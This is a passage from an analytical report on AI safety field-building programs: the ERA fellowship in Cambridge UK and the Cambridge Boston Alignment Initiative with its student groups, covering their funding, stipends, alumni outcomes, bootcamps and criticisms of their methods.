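ERA at first said only that it wanted to concentrate on "an increasingly capable emerging technology". When a former staff member pointed out that AI had fit that description a year earlier, ERA gave fuller reasons. Cambridge had strong AI research groups to work with, and the fellowship shared a building with other AI safety projects. ERA also thought its AI alumni had done especially well, and noted that four of the six former fellows it had profiled were still working on AI safety. It suggested that young researchers could have an impact more easily in AI than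 in established fields such as nuclear policy.

Moritz von Knebel, who had managed ERA's AI governance fellows and briefly been its associate director, doubted the comparison. There had been more AI fellows, von Knebel remembered them as more senior, and many more jobs had opened in AI than in nuclear or climate work, so the AI fellows' success was weak evidence of how much the fellowship had helped them. The Cambridge research groups had also existed throughout.

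A former research manager for climate change added that ERA had only ever had seven climate fellows, too few to judge. In one of the subjects outside AI, three quarters of the 2022 fellows had since gone into AI risk anyway, through jobs or offers of PhD places. The former manager accepted that junior people could find work more easily in AI, and thought that this on balance favoured the change. But if jobs were plentiful and applicants keen, the manager argued, many of them would have entered the field without ERA, or would have taken a place from someone almost as good. Climate or nuclear fellows who arrived with little interest in existential risk might succeed less often but owe more of their success to ERA.

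The alumni figures can't settle that objection. ERA didn't mention its funder in its explanation. When Open Philanthropy awarded the 2024 money in January, the grant was already for a fellowship on risks from advanced AI, but it isn't clear whether Open Philanthropy asked for the narrower subject or ERA proposed it.

### The programs of 2026

ERA ran one eight-week fellowship in the summer of 2025 and scheduled two for 2026. The winter fellowship, from 2 February to 27 March, was also eight weeks long, according to *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*. The summer fellowship, from 6 July to 11 September, was ten weeks long. ERA also announced a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity for the same ten weeks, which partly brought back biosecurity, one of the subjects it had dropped.

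The next fellowship starts on 18 January 2027 and pays £10,000 for ten weeks (Reuben, 2026, *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*). That is £1,000 a week, up from £600 in 2023. Some of the increase may replace the free housing, which is missing from the new terms, although ERA still says elsewhere that it covers lodging. The best fellows can stay on for six months or more as paid Research Scholars. Selection now has an extra step. About a fifth of applicants get a first interview, and the most promising then have a shorter second one, when ERA contacts their references.

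The fellows, once mostly students new to research, now also include established professionals who are changing fields. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people, with seven in technical AI safety, eight in technical governance (such as ways to check what AI chips are being used for) and nine in AI governance. Only a handful are undergraduates. Others had spent about a decade at Google or the UN Development Programme, and one had advised the office of Spain's prime minister.

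### What is known about the alumni

ERA says it has supported more than 200 fellows across its programs. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of them, with employers that include the UK AI Security Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the RAND Corporation. ERA chose these 27 because they work on risks from advanced AI. The others may be in the field, outside it or still studying, so 27 out of 200 is not a success rate. One of the 27 is Gabriel Mukobi, who announced the Stanford AI Alignment group in 2022, so the Stanford and Cambridge programs could both count his career as an outcome.

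The six profiles that ERA published in October 2023 are more informative, though ERA warned that they were not "a representative sample". Claire Dennis came to the 2023 fellowship from a master's degree at Princeton and wrote about what the UN could do to govern AI. She then worked at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Dennis called the fellowship "a pivotal step", but she had already studied AI policy at Princeton and held a fellowship at the Responsible AI Institute.

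Iyngkarran Kumar made a stronger claim: without ERA, he very probably would not have had his next job, forecasting the effects of advanced AI. He too had a head start, having spent most of two years reading about AI risk and run a reading group at Durham. Catherine Brewer, then a first-year student at Oxford, studied the use of AI in state surveillance. She went on to a summer fellowship at GovAI and now makes grants at Coefficient Giving.

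Sarah Weiler, who worked on nuclear risk, became a data scientist at the European Commission. Researchers who had noticed her project invited her to join another on nuclear risk, which she thought would have been very unlikely otherwise. She isn't among the 27, and a list restricted to AI would omit her case even if it was one of the program's clearer effects.

One 2025 fellow credited ERA with "a big counterfactual impact" on *Deep Ignorance*, a paper on making AI models safer by removing dangerous biology from their training data. The fellow said that advice from the research manager, speakers and other fellows led to more effort to show the work to people at leading AI companies. This testimonial is more specific than most, but the effect is more modest than it first sounds, since the advice was mainly about who should see the paper.

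In 2023 ERA's staff guessed that about 80% of former fellows were still doing work relevant to existential risk, and that about 60% were doing direct research. They based this on personal contact and some quick searching. Most of the alumni were still studying for degrees. In July 2023 Shiralkar listed a proper impact evaluation among the posts ERA meant to publish by the end of September, but by October ERA was saying only that it "might" publish one. The finished series, collected in ERA (2023), doesn't include the evaluation, and it doesn't seem to have appeared since. The nearly 50 people ERA interviewed but did not accept in 2023 would have been a useful comparison group.

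### Fellows who go on to another fellowship

The best outside evidence comes from Christopher Clay, who compiled the careers of 647 current and former fellows of nine programs, including ERA, MATS and GovAI. Of the 84 people from ERA, 17 (20.2%) took another fellowship afterwards, compared with 15 of 218 (6.9%) from MATS and 11.1% across all nine programs. MATS fellows were more likely to have already done another fellowship (15.1%, against 9.5% at ERA). Clay concluded that ERA sends more fellows on to other programs than its reputation would suggest. The dataset has 13 links between ERA and GovAI, and no other pair of programs has more.

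Clay thought that so many repeat fellowships did not seem "enormously efficient". If one fellowship is enough to prepare someone for a job, a second takes a place that a newcomer could have had. One commenter saw less of a problem, because a fellowship pays for about three months of a career change and provides a mentor, and some people need six months. Another commenter, who had applied to several of the programs, thought that MATS and GovAI expected more experience than ERA did.

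For ERA, the better explanation seems to be that a second fellowship is a normal step in a career change. Many of its early fellows were undergraduates, who had no reason to be looking for a permanent job in September. Brewer's route from ERA to GovAI and then to grantmaking fits a program for beginners. But a funder that pays for two fellowships before someone starts work should count the cost of both. ERA's newer fellows fit this explanation less clearly, since several people in the summer 2026 group had already been through MATS, Talos or similar programs.

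The figures are rough. Clay used AI tools to extract some of the data and judged by eye, without a formal definition, who counted as working in AI safety. The 84 people from ERA are well under half of those it has supported, and it isn't clear how the others would compare. Current and recent fellows have had little time to start a second fellowship, so the share who eventually do may be higher.

A commenter asked Clay for data on fellows who had joined the companies building the most advanced AI, and on the jobs they took. A safety fellow who goes on to make models more powerful might do harm by the funder's own standards, but would still look like a success in a count of people working in AI. Clay estimated that 4.5% of fellows, or around 30 people across all nine programs, had joined these companies outside their safety teams. Clay gave no separate figure for ERA and no breakdown by company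 or type of work.

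## Cambridge, Massachusetts: student groups, bootcamps and a fellowship

### From a reading group to a charity

CBAI grew out of a student reading group. In spring 2022 Alexander "Xander" Davies, a Harvard undergraduate, helped start the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). Students had spent the previous semester handing out copies of *The Precipice* and holding dinners about existential risk, so they already knew whom to invite. About 15 people met on Monday evenings to eat, read alignment papers in silence and discuss them afterwards. The group was running before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CBAI. Its early funding came from Juan Gil and an organisation called Worldline, according to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022).

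By the end of that year it had grown into two groups, AISST at Harvard and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). In December 2022 Davies founded CBAI with Trevor Levin, Kuhan Jeyapragasan and a fourth organiser, Alexandra. Jeyapragasan had helped design SERI's first summer program. The founders wanted more Boston-area students to go into AI safety research, and planned to provide offices, courses and events, according to *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2022). CBAI is the fiscal sponsor of both groups, as Manifund's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* explains, so their grants appear under its name.

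By 2024 at least two of the founders had only small formal roles. Jeyapragasan was president and Levin secretary, each unpaid and working about an hour a week. The treasurer, Annie Barnett, worked full-time until June, when Carson Ezell, a Harvard undergraduate and AISST member, took over, working five hours a week.

CBAI's purpose has also changed. It now describes itself as a research organisation that produces its own work and runs fellowships. In 2026 it was advertising for staff, aiming to quadruple its team.

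### Grants to CBAI

Open Philanthropy's database has 13 entries for CBAI from January 2023 to May 2025, totaling about $4.0 million. About two thirds of the money was for the two student groups and their offices. The largest grant, $1,170,000, covers the running costs of both, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. Some of the dates come from Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* or from references in later grants.

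| Use | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student groups | Undated | $143,751 | MAIA office | Open Philanthropy |
| Student groups | Probably March 2023 | $151,678 | AISST office | Open Philanthropy |
| Student groups | November 2023 | $550,000 | AISST education and outreach | Open Philanthropy |
| Student groups | December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA running costs and office | Good Ventures |
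| Student groups | October 2024 | $1,170,000 | AISST and MAIA running costs | Good Ventures |
| General field-building | Undated | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including the student groups | Open Philanthropy |
| Bootcamps | January 2023 | $284,629 | Two grants for bootcamps and a student research program | Open Philanthropy |
| Bootcamps | Undated | $42,807 | Bootcamp | Open Philanthropy |
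| Organiser workshops | August 2023 | $38,220 | Workshop for organisers of university AI groups | Open Philanthropy |
| Organiser workshops | December 2023 | $66,950 | The same | Open Philanthropy |
| Organiser workshops | 2024 | $78,000 | The same | Open Philanthropy |
| Conference | May 2025 | $140,000 | Three-day event on artificial general intelligence | Longterm Wiki |
| Summer fellowship | 2025 | $350,000 | Research fellowship | Good Ventures |

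These sums are unusually large for student groups. The October 2024 grant alone comes to $585,000 per group, although it may cover more than one year. The figure for a typical group is about $7,500 a year, according to Gertler's reply to the Washington Post.

No later grant to CBAI seems to be public. CBAI expanded in 2026, so it presumably had another donor, savings or a grant the funder has not announced.

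### Who paid, and how much of CBAI's income it was

In 2023 and 2024 CBAI received the money from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($2,399,420), the Open Philanthropy Action Fund ($975,986) and the Good Ventures Foundation ($151,678), according to tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*. The total of $3,527,084 is only $838 more than the database total for the same two years.

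The individual payments match less well than the totals. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's 2024 figure of $1,849,420 is exactly the sum of three database grants: the October 2024 award and two from December 2023, one to MAIA and one for a workshop. But only one of the Action Fund's six payments, $38,220 for a workshop, has an exact match. Another was $180,000 for a "bootcamp on cybersecurity", a subject that appears in none of the 13 entries. The same money may be divided differently in the two lists, which would explain the close totals but not the cybersecurity label.

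CBAI had revenue of $1,497,763 in 2023 and $1,968,408 in 2024, according to Grantable. The total is slightly less than the three bodies say they paid, so practically all of CBAI's income came from grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. If CBAI counted the $151,678 for the AISST office in 2023, a year before Good Ventures reported it, the 2023 figures agree to within $99, leaving a gap of about $61,000 in 2024.

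CBAI spent about $1.1 million in each year. Its assets rose from $374,343 to $1,361,474 during 2024, probably because it had not yet spent much of the October grant.

### What the student groups do

Most people join through the introductory reading course. In autumn 2022 the two groups received more than 230 applications and enrolled about 130 people in 13 weekly sections. Nearly all the section leaders had done research in AI safety, and most were PhD students. Participants did the reading over a meal during the two-hour meetings, so that nobody was unprepared.

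By early December about 60 of the 130 were still attending. Dropout was worse at MIT. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), the organisers blamed part of the dropout on the order of the readings. Many participants most liked the recent work on how neural networks work internally, but the course only reached it in weeks seven and eight, after many had left. A smaller course on AI governance kept 14 of its 15 participants.

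The courses are now shorter, at eight weeks. AISST has usually had over a hundred applicants a semester for its technical course and accepted about half, according to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. Its policy course has had similar numbers, according to its *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*. MAIA puts about 10 people in each section, with two leaders, and accepts applicants from outside MIT.

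People who finish a course can apply to become members. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 2023 that AISST had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and about 50 other students in its reading course. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) now claims more than 300 active members, but it doesn't define "active", so the figure is hard to compare with AISST's 35. According to MAIA's *Get Involved*, members get office access at any hour, computing power for experiments and weekly research discussions.

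In autumn 2022 the groups also paired 20 students with mentors to do research during term, but the program began in late October and most participants did little research. One organiser thought students benefited mostly by learning skills, and had told them that some of the projects were unlikely to help with alignment.

Several times a year the groups take students to a weekend workshop in Essex, Massachusetts. According to an advertisement by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) for a *Workshops and Events Lead*, there are five per academic year, each with about 40 participants and 10 guests, and the plan is to hold eight. CAIAC, another student group, attended the April 2025 workshop and met groups from Boston University and Georgia Tech. The speakers included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which tests what AI models can do. These weekends are open to ordinary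 members, whereas the three organiser workshops in the table were for people who run university AI groups.

The 2025 conference had a different audience. AISST members planned it with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center so researchers, public intellectuals and policymakers could discuss a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

### The machine-learning bootcamps

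CBAI planned its first bootcamp for January 2023. The bootcamp was for students interested in AI safety who had little experience of machine learning, and it followed a curriculum from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The current version is called CAMBRIA, the Cambridge Bootcamp for Research in Interpretability and Alignment. Participants need only know Python programming and some linear algebra. They work through ARENA, a widely used set of exercises. They build transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) and train systems by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. They also practise mechanistic interpretability, studying the activity inside a network to work out how it produces its answers. By the end they should be able to reproduce a published paper's results in code.

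The first edition of CAMBRIA lasted three weeks and had 20 participants. One of them, who had taken part in or worked for several similar programs, recommended it wholeheartedly in *CAMBRIA's 1st edition*, but found the final project too compressed and wanted sessions for reviewing the material. In July 2026 CBAI scheduled a three-week edition in New York, according to Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker.

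### The research fellowship

In summer 2025 CBAI began a full-time research fellowship near Harvard Square. It advertised up to 15 places, with an $8,000 stipend for two months, meals, and either housing or up to $2,500 a month towards it. If CBAI filled every place and its only funding for the program was Open Philanthropy's $350,000, it had about $23,000 per fellow, somewhat less than the same rough calculation gives for ERA's 2023 fellowship.

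A second round followed in spring 2026, paying $8,000 for ten weeks (*Research Fellow (Spring 2026)*). The summer 2026 program paid $10,000 for nine weeks (*Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*). Both offered free housing to people from outside the area and up to $10,000 in computing power. AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* puts the summer group at 30 fellows, twice the number of places in 2025. Both undergraduates and postdoctoral researchers can apply. CBAI can't sponsor visas, so foreign applicants need existing permission to work in the US.

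Each fellow sets the direction of the research with a mentor, often from Harvard, MIT or Northeastern University. A CBAI research manager meets the fellow often, comments on the work and helps when an experiment fails. ERA divides the work between mentors and research managers in much the same way. CBAI has also advertised for someone to run a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity (Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Program Lead, AIxBio*), a subject ERA took up the same year.

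### Papers and jobs

Neither CBAI nor the groups seem to have published the share of participants who went on to work in AI safety. CBAI's evidence on its first fellows, in 2025, is a few sentences in its job advertisement *Research Manager, AI Safety*. Organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, singled out one of the fellows' papers, and others were accepted at ICLR, another leading conference. Some fellows had joined Redwood Research or Goodfire, an interpretability company. The advertisement doesn't give the number of papers or jobs. ERA's list of 27 alumni is more informative, although it is hand-picked.

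The groups' papers are easier to examine. AISST counted more than 24 papers and governance works by its members between June 2024 and the end of that summer, and it describes about 25. Two members, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard and a former postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern who had moved to Anthropic, worked on nine of them, including three about medical MRI scans. These two researchers would almost certainly have published without a student group, and AISST acknowledges that many members arrive with the skills they need.

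Undergraduates did some of the other work. Ezell was a first author of a paper arguing that auditors can't judge an AI system properly if they see only its answers. Rowan Wang contributed to a method that interrupts a language model when activity inside it looks harmful. These are better evidence for the groups, but the students also worked with outside research teams, who deserve part of the credit. MAIA's total of 43 papers includes work by alumni and doesn't separate what people wrote as members from what they wrote later.

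Several early organisers have gone on to work in the field. Sam Marks, who organised the first large reading course and sat on CBAI's board in 2024, went to Anthropic. Max Nadeau, deputy director of AISST in 2023, became a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. MAIA lists OpenAI, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the employers of its members and alumni, but doesn't say how many went to each. A group is least likely to have drawn its organisers into the field, since they were already committed enough to start it.

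### Objections to paying for student groups

No outsider seems to have published a critique of these two groups specifically. Their organisers have written openly about their methods, some of which invite the usual objections to donor-funded campus groups.

The organisers may have put social pressure on students. They recruited through friends and direct messages. In the first semester, one of them contacted most members before most meetings and asked people to say if they would miss a week. Several people at each retreat in 2022 said afterwards that they were much more likely to choose a career in AI alignment or a related field. The organisers present all this as good practice and don't discuss whether students found it hard to say no. More than half of the students in the first large course dropped out, so leaving was probably not very difficult.

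The groups may also expose students to a narrow range of views. AISST at first admitted only people who were considering a career in alignment, and most retreat guests came from AI safety organisations, AI companies or Open Philanthropy. The organisers replied that a group about AI safety could attract people with more varied motives than one about effective altruism. They also held a debate on whether a standard way of training models with human feedback does more harm than good. The debate showed real disagreement, though among people who mostly accept that AI could be catastrophic.

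AISST deliberately put technical puzzles first on its website and said little there about existential risk, partly because this attracted members. This raises the question of whether students know what they are joining. The group's organisers answered that the introductory course covers the dangers anyway.

The offices cost at least $295,429, the sum of the two grants that were only for office space. The organisers defended them by pointing out that in autumn 2022 AISST, which held nearly all its meetings in one convenient place, kept more of its students than MAIA, which moved between classrooms. But MAIA had also started later in the term, and fewer of its participants had joined with friends. Dropout figures from after MAIA got its own office would be a better test, but MAIA doesn't appear to have published any.

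AISST's founders themselves raised a more serious risk, that a student who discovers AI through the group might later help build harmful systems or bring powerful AI closer. They said they were working to reduce that risk. In its advertisement for research managers, CBAI counts it as a success when fellows "secure positions at top labs", without specifying safety work.
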